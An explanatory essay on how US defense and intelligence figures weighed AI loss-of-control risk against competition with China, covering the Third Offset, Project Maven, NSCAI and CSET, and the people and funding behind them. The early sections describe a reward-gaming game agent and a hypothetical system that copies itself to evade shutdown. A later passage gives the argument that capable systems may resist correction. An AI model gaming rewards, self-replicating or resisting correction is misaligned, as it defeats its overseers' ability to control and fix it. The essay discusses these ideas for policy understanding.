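# How national security professionals came to frame AI risk in Washington

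## The two dangers and the Washington security world before 2018

Since about 2017, people with careers in US defense and intelligence have helped decide which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) Washington treats as urgent. Some worked in the Pentagon or the White House, others in think tanks, on commissions or inside AI companies. Two dangers have competed for their attention: that people will lose control of a powerful AI system, and that a foreign state, usually China, will get ahead of the United States in building or using AI. Both worries existed before 2018, but mostly among separate groups of people who had very different machines in mind.

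### Four kinds of danger

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Suppose engineers train a program to play a boat-racing video game and reward it for points. If hitting targets along the course earns points, the program may learn to circle among them and never finish the race. The program is maximizing what the engineers rewarded, even though they wanted it to finish the race.

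Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain a system. It is a wider term than misalignment, which is one cause of it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, described how it might happen even after a successful shutdown. A system starts copies of itself on other machines to help with its task. Its operators switch off the original, but the shutdown command never reaches the copies, which may by then have started copies of their own.

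Misuse means that a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The AI itself can be working properly, as when a gang has a language model write a convincing, personal fraud email to each of ten thousand pensioners.

Rivalry is the danger that another state gains an advantage over the United States through AI. For example, Kania (2017) wrote in *Battlefield Singularity*, a Washington think tank's study of Chinese military writing, that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), might use large numbers of swarming robots to overwhelm a US aircraft carrier's defenses.

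A measure against one of these dangers can worsen another. A company that tests a new model for six extra months has a better chance of catching misalignment before release, but it may lose its lead if a Chinese competitor is four months behind and does not pause. The extent of the conflict depends on the size of that lead, how much the extra testing would find, and whether the competitor has to test as well. Politicians faced this argument in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm invests in AI companies and so had its own reasons to dislike the bill, which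 makes the slogan poor evidence of how much of their lead companies would have lost by testing.

### How security policy is made

Several institutions shape US security policy. The National Security Council, made up of the president and senior cabinet members and supported by a White House staff, coordinates the departments and brings disputed choices to the president. The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, runs the armed forces and decides what they buy. Intelligence agencies such as the CIA collect information about foreign states and judge what those states can do and what they intend. Congress controls the budget and can set up commissions to advise it. One of these, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Congress in 2013 that China's military investments were already changing the balance of power in Asia (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021, *A History of the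 Third Offset, 2014–2018*). In 2018 Congress created another, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

Think tanks are private institutes that publish policy proposals and employ many former officials. Federally funded research and development centers are also privately run, but they do long-term research for a government sponsor. RAND, a nonprofit research organization in California, operates one for the Pentagon's leadership, the military commands and the defense intelligence agencies.

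People often move between these places. Robert Work retired from the Marine Corps as a colonel in 2001 and joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank that had earlier run wargames against an opponent modeled on a rising China. In 2009 President Obama nominated him as under secretary of the Navy. He left in 2013 to run another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In January 2014 he and Shawn Brimley, a former director of strategic planning on the National Security Council staff, published a CNAS report, *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*. It urged the military to prepare for unmanned and autonomous weapons. By that May, Work was back in the Pentagon as deputy secretary, its second-ranking official, with the authority to act on his own report. Greg Grant, who had written speeches for more than one secretary of defense, became Work's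 special assistant and is now a fellow at CNAS, according to Small Wars Journal's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025).

This habit gives the person who thought an idea through the chance to carry it out, but it also keeps the circle of people involved small. Even the standard history of Work's program comes from inside that circle. Gentile and colleagues wrote it at RAND, a military history office sponsored it, and much of it is based on interviews with Work and his aides.

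### The security dilemma

Imagine two neighboring states that do not want a war. The first is nervous about its coast and buys a network of sensors and missiles that automatically picks out approaching ships. The second cannot tell what its neighbor intends, but it can see that the new missiles could also cover a landing on its own beaches, so it buys a similar network and some bombers. The first state takes the bombers as proof of hostile plans and buys more missiles. Both have now spent a great deal of money and are less safe than when they started.

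Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In the best-known treatment, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that states escape it more easily when being exploited would do them little harm and when each side expects the other to cooperate. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* uses the dilemma to explain how states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. The dilemma is worst when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. That distinction is hard to draw for AI, because software that finds trucks in aerial video is equally useful to a border guard and an invader.

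The reasoning assumes that both states mainly want to be safe. If one wants to expand, restraint by the other may help it do so. Much of the later argument about China and AI is about which of these situations the United States is in.

### The Third Offset

By 2014 the US military had spent more than a decade fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. In that time, China and Russia had built long-range missiles and air defenses that could keep US forces at a distance. The ratio of US to Chinese defense spending also fell, from about seven to one in 2010 to 3.7 to one in 2015, according to Johansen and Kruck's *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (2025).

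Work called his answer the Third Offset. In Pentagon usage, offsetting an opponent's strength means countering it with something different instead of matching it in equal numbers. Work explained the history in Brussels in April 2016, in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*. In the 1950s the United States made up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies with battlefield nuclear weapons. From the mid-1970s it did so with guided munitions and the networks that aim them. By 2014 China and Russia also had guided munitions, and Work expected the next advantage to come from AI and autonomy.

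Work pictured a battle network in three layers: sensors to find out what is happening, a command system to decide what to do, and aircraft, missiles or other weapons to carry out the decision. AI would help people work faster in every layer. Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset Foster Innovation for the Force of the Future* lists his priorities as learning machines, human-machine collaboration, equipment such as exoskeletons, mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and better autonomous weapons. Since companies now led the research, the Pentagon also sought allies in Silicon Valley. In 2016 it set up a Defense Innovation Board with Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, as its first chair.

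The Third Offset treated China as a potential adversary, a view that much of the government did not yet accept. When Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the initiative on November 15, 2014, the White House was trying to build a friendlier relationship with Beijing, and Work and others complained that it would not accept language describing China that way. Intelligence analysts disagreed among themselves, and their reports included both views. The 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of Work's ideas. Gentile and colleagues consider this the Third Offset's main success, though they do not call the program the direct cause of the change in thinking. They considered it too early to tell whether the technology had offset anything, and they point out that no Soviet invasion ever tested the two earlier offsets on which Work modeled his own.

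Work did talk about machines running out of control, mostly because audiences kept bringing up killer robots. He said in Brussels that the purpose was "not to create Terminator or Skynet", the machines of the *Terminator* films, and that in the American conception humans would always make the decisions on lethal force. Missile defense was the hard case because nobody can sort out sixty incoming missiles by hand. There, a person would make the decision and the machine would then "do exactly what it is programmed to do". Work treated control as a matter of who gives the order. The boat-racing program shows why that is not enough, since a system can follow its training exactly and still do the wrong thing.

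### Project Maven

On April 26, 2017, Work signed the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), which brought modern machine learning into military intelligence on a serious scale. He wrote that the Pentagon had to "move much faster" to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Surveillance drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so the team's first job was to supply software that would spot objects in the footage and alert a person. The team would run in 90-day sprints and report to Work every month.

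Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Air Force, who ran the Pentagon office for intelligence support to combat forces, directed the project. He began with a staff of six, and the software was soon in use against the Islamic State, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps, who led the team's daily work, described the software at a conference covered in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He said it would look for 38 classes of objects and hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three, but he said AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

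"We are in an AI arms race," Cukor also said, and he went on to name the big five internet companies as the competitors, rather than China.

Work's memo contains nothing about software that fails or behaves unexpectedly. When an analyst checks a program's output, the likely accident is a missed truck or a wrong label. Such an error can be deadly if an air strike follows, but it has little to do with a machine that resists being switched off. The trade publication Breaking Defense also used *The Terminator* to make this distinction, telling readers "This is not SkyNet" in *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017).

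### China's 2017 plan

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), followed within two weeks. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time.

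American readers noticed the last date. The news site Axios headlined its report *China declares AI war with US* (2017). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* called for a surge of money and attention like the one that followed Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Other passages got less notice. In them, the Chinese drafters admitted that their country trailed in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, and said they wanted some means of assessing and controlling AI systems in place by 2025.

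Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to this plan. Work's circle had worried about China for at least three years by then, but had seen AI as a way to win a military competition. After July 2017, leadership in AI became something to win or lose in its own right.

The security dilemma explains much of how the two countries came to compete over AI. The State Council justified its plan partly by pointing to the national AI strategies of other major countries, and the Obama administration had published one the previous October. Kania found that PLA thinkers had studied US military programs closely and feared that a "generational gap" would open between the two forces. But fear was not the only motive. The plan also aimed to build a first-mover advantage, and Kania described an army that meant to overtake the United States as well as catch up with it. She advised Washington to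 compete harder and to look for ways to limit the instability that an arms race could bring.

### The safety researchers

Kania said in a footnote that she used "AI" to mean narrow AI, systems that do one kind of task. A few dozen researchers at universities, nonprofits and companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Everitt and colleagues define as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of tasks.

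The researchers' central argument has two steps. First, intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so a very capable system could skillfully pursue a pointless or harmful aim. Second, almost any aim gives a system reason to acquire resources, keep itself running and prevent changes to its goals. A capable system with a slightly wrong aim might therefore resist correction. This argument led the researchers to study how to specify the right goal, stop a system from gaming its reward, make its decisions understandable, and build a system that lets people repair it (which they call corrigibility). Most expected to have time to solve these problems. In one survey, 352 machine-learning researchers gave a median date of 2061 for AI that does every task better than human workers.

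The research agendas that Everitt and colleagues compared hardly dealt with war or foreign policy. Only the one from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was broad enough to include AGI's military consequences. "It could be said that public policy on AGI does not exist," they wrote. They regarded talk of an arms race as a harmful trend and cited a proposal to describe AGI less as a race, because a developer rushing to win would probably build something unsafe. The same proposal named the military as a possible ally, since armed forces want predictable equipment.

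A few people moved between the security and AI safety communities. Kania thanked Miles Brundage for comments on her draft, and a few months later Brundage was lead author of a report, with contributors from 14 organizations, on the malicious use of AI, the danger on which soldiers and safety researchers could most easily agree. Intelligence officials heard about AGI separately, from Sam Altman of OpenAI. He told them in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

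## Who moved between government, think tanks and AI companies, and who paid

The few people who moved between the security and AI safety communities in 2017 gained an institution in early 2019, when Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on the security effects of AI. Its director was Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research arm. Georgetown described CSET as the largest center in the country for AI and policy. By 2026, people who had worked there had moved to the White House, the Commerce Department, RAND and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

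The other meeting place was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which published its final report in March 2021. Many people in this table served on one or the other.

| Person | Background | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Economist; director of the intelligence research agency IARPA | NSCAI commissioner, from 2018; head of CSET, 2019–2021; White House, 2021–2022; chief executive of RAND since July 2022 |
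| Ben Buchanan | Academic specialist in cybersecurity | CSET, from 2019; White House, 2021–2025; Johns Hopkins University |
| Tarun Chhabra | Pentagon speechwriter; National Security Council planner | Brookings; CSET; National Security Council, 2021–2025; Anthropic, by September 2025 |
| Saif Khan | Technology lawyer | CSET; National Security Council; House committee on China; Commerce Department; Institute for Progress |
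| Chris McGuire | State Department expert on nuclear arms control | NSCAI research director; National Security Council, 2022–2024; Council on Foreign Relations |
| Helen Toner | Analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy | CSET, from 2019; OpenAI board, 2021–2023; head of CSET since September 2025 |
| Eric Schmidt | Chief executive and later chairman of Google | NSCAI chair; founder of the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021 |
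| Robert Work | Marine colonel; deputy secretary of defense, 2014–2017 | NSCAI vice chair |
| Ylli Bajraktari | Pentagon and White House official | NSCAI executive director; head of the Special Competitive Studies Project, from 2021 |
| Jack Shanahan | Air Force general; director of Project Maven | Head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2018–2020; Center for a New American Security |
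| Mark Beall | Head of AI policy at the Defense Department | Gladstone AI; a political committee, 2024 |
| Paul Nakasone | Army general; head of the National Security Agency, 2018–2024 | OpenAI board, from June 2024 |
| James Baker | Head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, 2015–2025 | Anthropic, from May 2026; Council on Foreign Relations |
| Sasha Baker | Pentagon policy official | OpenAI, in post by April 2026 |

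### Career officials who went to think tanks

Work stepped down as deputy secretary of defense in July 2017. Senator Jack Reed, then the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, nominated him to the commission, according to NSCAI, and he became its vice chair. Shanahan, who had directed Project Maven, went on to run the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's first central office for AI, and retired in 2020. In March 2026 he was an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, the think tank Work once led. He spoke there on a panel about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon (Broadband Breakfast, *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’*, 2026).

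McGuire was a career official for more than a decade. He was the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia and later an assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer. He then directed research and analysis for NSCAI. From 2022 to 2024 he was the second-ranking official in the National Security Council's technology office, where he worked on export controls, the legal limits on what American companies may sell abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations lists him as a senior fellow for China and emerging technologies (*Chris McGuire*).

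Before becoming NSCAI's executive director, Bajraktari served under Robert Work at the Pentagon and as chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded a private think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue what the commission had been doing. Bajraktari has led SCSP from the start.

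Beall went from the Pentagon to Gladstone AI, a consulting firm he had co-founded. In October 2022 the State Department's nonproliferation bureau commissioned a $250,000 report from the firm on the security risks of advanced AI. Beall was one of its three authors. He launched Americans for AI Safety the day the report came out in March 2024, and described it to VentureBeat as the first super PAC for AI safety. (A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections.) He had already left Gladstone, and one of the firm's founders told VentureBeat that it had no part in the timing. By 2025 he ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group.

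### Officials who joined AI companies

Nakasone led the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and the military's Cyber Command. He retired from the Army in early 2024, and that June OpenAI appointed him to its board and the board's safety and security committee. Sasha Baker became the company's head of national security policy. In April 2026 she told an SCSP conference that analysts, soldiers and diplomats would need training to keep applying "appropriate human judgment", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026).

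Anthropic hired Chhabra, who had a longer record in government than most who came through CSET. He wrote speeches for a secretary of defense and planned strategy at the National Security Council, then worked at Brookings and CSET. From 2021 to 2025 he coordinated US policy on technology competition with China, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He was Anthropic's head of national security policy by September 4, 2025, when he recorded the podcast interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* with Schneider. He was also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026).

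James Baker ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compares the long-term military prospects of the United States and its rivals. The Trump administration closed it temporarily in 2025. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic as "strategist-in-residence", to lead its analysis of competition with China and of AI's effects on American institutions. The company was then in the middle of a six-month withdrawal from federal service, which President Trump had ordered, according to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026). Council on Foreign Relations' *Jim Baker* lists a fellowship there that he holds at the same time. (Jamie Baker, a former military appeals judge who was a founding fellow of CSET, is a different person.)

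Former officials also advise Anthropic without working there full time. Anthropic (2025) named eleven people to a national security advisory council that August. They include former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, former CIA deputy director David Cohen, former acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan (no relation to General Shanahan), and the two people who ran the nation's nuclear weapons agency under Presidents Trump and Biden. The company wanted them to help find defense and intelligence uses for its models. It already had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon.

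Several council members also held posts connected to think tanks, government or Anthropic. Richard Fontaine was chief executive of CNAS and a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and Kuiken also advised SCSP. According to RAND's *Leadership*, its board of trustees in April 2026 included Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, one of the two former nuclear weapons chiefs, and Chuck Hagel, the defense secretary who announced the Third Offset.

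Some of the companies' best-known policy hires came from outside the defense and intelligence agencies. Dean Ball, who helped shape the second Trump administration's early AI policy as an adviser in the White House science office, joined OpenAI in June 2026. He leads a new team on policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic's new head of global affairs, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is a former California Supreme Court justice who had been running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. At Carnegie, he co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation and national security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

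### Researchers who entered government through a think tank

Before CSET existed, Matheny had worked at Oxford University, the World Bank and a biosecurity center, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which also lists a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health. He then rose to run IARPA, which pays for risky research on behalf of the intelligence agencies, and co-chaired the group that wrote the Obama administration's 2016 plan for AI research. Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, nominated him to NSCAI, so from 2019 he served as a commissioner while running CSET.

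Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and left in June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, says he was deputy assistant to the president, coordinator for technology at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security in the White House science office. Chhabra later held the coordinator's title. RAND (2022) announced Matheny's appointment as its chief executive on June 7, after a search committee had looked at nearly 200 possible leaders. He started on July 5 and was still in the post in July 2026.

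Buchanan came from academia. His first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), applied the security dilemma to hacking between states. He was a founding fellow of CSET and ran its project on AI and cybersecurity, then worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025. He was special adviser for AI from June 2023 until January 2025, according to Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025). He is now an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*.

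Khan trained in physics and law and worked as an intellectual property lawyer at technology companies, including Hewlett-Packard. At CSET he studied the semiconductor industry. He then handled chips, AI and quantum technology at the National Security Council, advised the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and became the commerce secretary's principal adviser on AI. The Commerce Department administers most export controls, so that job put him close to decisions about which chips China could buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists him as a fellow in *Saif Khan*.

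According to their official biographies, Chhabra led the development of policy on export controls, and McGuire crafted and carried out the controls on chips. The news site Semafor, cited by the Washington Examiner, called Buchanan one of the key architects of the limits on chip exports. Official biographies are better evidence of where someone worked than of what they decided. All three men worked on export controls, but these accounts are not enough to determine how much credit each deserves.

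Toner went from a funder to a think tank and then to a company's board without holding a government job. She advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at Open Philanthropy, spent time in Beijing studying Chinese AI for an Oxford research center, and joined CSET at its founding as director of strategy. She was on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when she and three other directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days and she left. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) announced that she would take over from Dewey Murdick that September. She was still interim director when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but by August CSET's *Helen Toner* listed her as executive director.

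### Technology executives on the commission

Schmidt had run Google for a decade and never had a career in government. He was already chairing the Defense Innovation Board when Mac Thornberry, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, nominated him to NSCAI, which he also went on to chair. Thornberry has since left Congress and was chairing RAND's National Security Advisory Board in July 2026.

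NSCAI had fifteen members. Congressional leaders from both parties picked twelve, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one. At least four besides Schmidt held senior jobs at large technology companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Membership was part-time, so Jassy kept running a business that sold computing to the government while he helped advise it on AI. Two others, Chris Darby and Gilman Louie, had run In-Q-Tel, the fund that invests in start-ups for the CIA. The rest included university researchers, a former telecommunications regulator and a former Pentagon purchasing official.

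### Who is a veteran

Work, Shanahan and Nakasone are military veterans, with long careers in the Marine Corps, Air Force and Army respectively. So is James Baker, who held strategy posts "in and out of uniform", according to his Council on Foreign Relations biography.

Journalists also use "veteran" for anyone with long experience in security policy. That looser meaning covers McGuire, Chhabra and Bajraktari, who spent years as civilians in defense or diplomatic jobs, and Matheny, whose awards include the National Intelligence Superior Service Medal. Buchanan and Khan first worked in government after joining CSET, so they are national security practitioners but hardly veterans. Schmidt and Toner are neither practitioners nor veterans. Schmidt advised the Pentagon as an outsider, and Toner has a master's degree in security studies and has testified to several congressional committees.

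### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act and the fellowships

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state or local government or an approved nonprofit for up to two years, and extend the loan for two more. A professor who takes a White House job would normally go on leave and draw a government salary, but one on loan under the act can stay on the university's payroll throughout. Anyone on loan has to follow federal ethics rules. The two institutions agree on who bears the cost, and the agency may repay all, some or none of the salary.

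Matheny hired Buchanan under this law, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained through a freedom of information request. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Open Philanthropy was paying for almost all of CSET at the time, but taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay while he worked in the White House. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no laws or ethics rules, that he took direction only from Biden and senior aides, and that President Trump had also used the law to hire AI experts.

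According to ARLIS, Khan was a visiting professor there while he served at the National Security Council. People on loan under the Act often hold two titles like this, but the titles alone do not prove that he was on loan.

Private donors can pay for government and think tank work by funding fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy as its main funder, recruits people who know about AI or biotechnology. It trains them and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, usually for a year or two. Congressional offices that take Horizon fellows get specialists at no cost to their budgets. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that AI fellows in federal agencies might be serving their organizations' funders.

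RAND also has a fellowship, but its fellows work at RAND. In *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, Matheny told Schneider in 2023 that fellows choose how to spend about 80 percent of their time and spend the other 20 percent on policy analysis for officials.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It created CSET in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant, partly because it thought security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents.

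Much of Open Philanthropy's case for the grant rested on Matheny, whose reputation it had checked in private conversations with defense and intelligence leaders. If he left, it wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it "would need to reconsider our support". CSET received another $8 million in January 2021, while Matheny was still director, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. Matheny left for the White House early that year. In August, Open Philanthropy gave CSET its second-largest grant, $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

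The three grants total $101.92 million. The Washington Examiner gives $97 million for 2019 to 2021, and a news item carried by CSET put the August grant at $42 million and the total at more than $100 million, but the foundation's own entries are the best record of what it awarded.

Once Matheny was at RAND, Open Philanthropy began giving money there, to be spent at his discretion.

| Date | Gift to RAND | Use |
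|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a new center for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training; research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Several programs |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, graduate school, China center and research fund |
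| No date given | $14 million | Biosecurity |

The first two gifts appear in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The April 2024 and May 2025 gifts appear in its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy lists the $5 million gift among its grants, and its *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records the $6 million gift. The six gifts total $32 million, or $46 million with the biosecurity money, which Open Philanthropy counts under pandemic preparedness rather than AI.

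RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in revenue in 2023, and the two gifts that year came to less than 5 percent of that revenue. But most of RAND's money is for answering questions that sponsors choose, though Matheny told Schneider that RAND owns the results. Gifts let RAND choose its own questions. Matheny said that, in absolute terms, RAND had as much unrestricted money as in its early years, or as CSET had, and perhaps more. He credited foundations, as well as some ambitious projects for sponsors such as the Office of Net Assessment, which James Baker then ran.

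Schmidt mainly funded his own institutions. He pays for SCSP through a family foundation, whereas Congress paid for NSCAI. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organization NSCAI listed as his affiliation, also financed science and technology fellowships, some of which placed people in federal agencies.

Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House. The Washington Examiner reported that his stake had grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

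## The view that falling behind China is the main danger

In March 2021 NSCAI told Congress and President Biden that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in what it called the AI era. Its main warning was that China could overtake the United States within ten years, though it also wrote two chapters about AI failures. Schmidt and Bajraktari continued to make the case about China at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), and in January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that treats moving too slowly as the main risk.

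### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim in NSCAI's *Final Report* that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act faster than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field. The report warns that human operators could not keep up with AI-run cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks, and that relying on them alone would be "an invitation to disaster". For example, an analyst who needed ten minutes to read an alarm could not stop hostile software that broke into a network and copied its files in thirty seconds.

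NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* argues that a military with the right technology would still be at a disadvantage if it lacked the right concepts and operations for using it. A country can therefore lead in AI research and still lose to one that adopts AI faster. The commissioners thought the US military's technical advantage could disappear within a decade. They had little combat experience on which to base this forecast, since they described the AI-enabled attacks seen so far as limited, the "tip of the iceberg".

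The next premise is that China is close enough to take the lead. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". They also worried that the United States no longer made the most advanced chips and that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, produced the vast majority of them.

The hardest premise to defend is that a lost lead is difficult to regain. The commissioners wrote that "advances in AI build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". In a January 2021 draft, NSCAI explained how this might work in business. A popular service collects more data, the data improve its algorithms, and the better service attracts more users, until a few companies dominate. If those companies were Chinese, Beijing could harvest foreigners' data and pressure their governments. According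 to Transformer, some people in Washington went further, believing that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

The business account fits search engines and online shops better than armies, which do not attract users in the same way. China's rise also counts against the premise, because a lead in AI cannot be very secure if a country that started behind can become a peer. Defenders can answer that China caught up partly through American investment, recruited talent and espionage, and that the United States could not count on the same help if it fell behind.

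The commissioners also expected that China, if it led in AI, would spread its methods of surveillance and repression, and the draft cites China's treatment of the Uyghur minority as a warning. It also notes that more than half of the world's advanced democracies use AI surveillance, so the difference between them and China lies in the laws and oversight that govern its use.

Schmidt and Work knew that much of this was uncertain. They borrowed a dilemma from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state: leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and by the time they know enough, it is often too late. This is an equally good reason not to wait for proof that China has won or for proof that people have lost control of an AI system, so it cannot settle which danger should come first.

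### What NSCAI asked for

Congress created the commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. According to NSCAI's *Preface*, the law required the commission to examine national competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, research, training, ethics and the risks of military use. The commissioners started work in spring 2019 and sent recommendations to Congress as they went, and some became law before the final report came out.

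The commissioners approved that report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). But Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on two chapters over perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. One chapter is about the Pentagon's digital foundations, and the other asks the government to pay for AI research and cloud computing, which both men's employers sell. Abstaining addressed the most direct conflicts, but companies that sell AI also benefit when the whole government feels it must hurry.

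The report has two parts of eight chapters each. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats, the armed forces, intelligence and the government's own use of AI. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers talent, research, patents, chips, export controls and allies.

| Area | Main recommendation |
|---|---|
| Research | Double non-defense spending on AI research every year, to $32 billion a year by 2026 |
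| Chips | Spend about $35 billion on American chipmaking and stay at least two generations ahead of China |
| Armed forces | Lay the foundations for widespread use of AI by 2025 |
| White House | Create a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president |
| Talent | Open a Digital Service Academy, start a civilian reserve of technologists and admit more skilled immigrants |
| Technology protection | Coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies |
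| Disinformation | Set up a task force and a round-the-clock operations center |

The research target implies a starting budget of about $1 billion in 2021, since doubling a budget five times multiplies it by 32. Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they wanted for AI research "a modest down payment" and expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years. They compared this with the $10 billion that President Eisenhower and Congress committed to the interstate highways in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 money. The commission also wanted Pentagon spending on AI to rise fivefold, according to Transformer.

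On March 12, 2021, commissioners Schmidt, Work, Gilman Louie and Mignon Clyburn testified at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees, one from Armed Services and one from Oversight and Reform. Their *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) repeated the report's executive summary almost word for word. They said the government was "neither organizing nor investing to win" against a committed competitor. The eight-page testimony includes one paragraph on making AI reliable and nothing on AGI.

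### Accidents, autonomous weapons and AGI in the report

Chapter 7 is about when people should trust an AI system. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the NSCAI commissioners' summary of the chapter, describes current systems as often brittle at the edges of their competence, and those edges as hard to predict. A program that recognizes tanks in desert photographs may fail in snow, and its users may not find out until they use it there.

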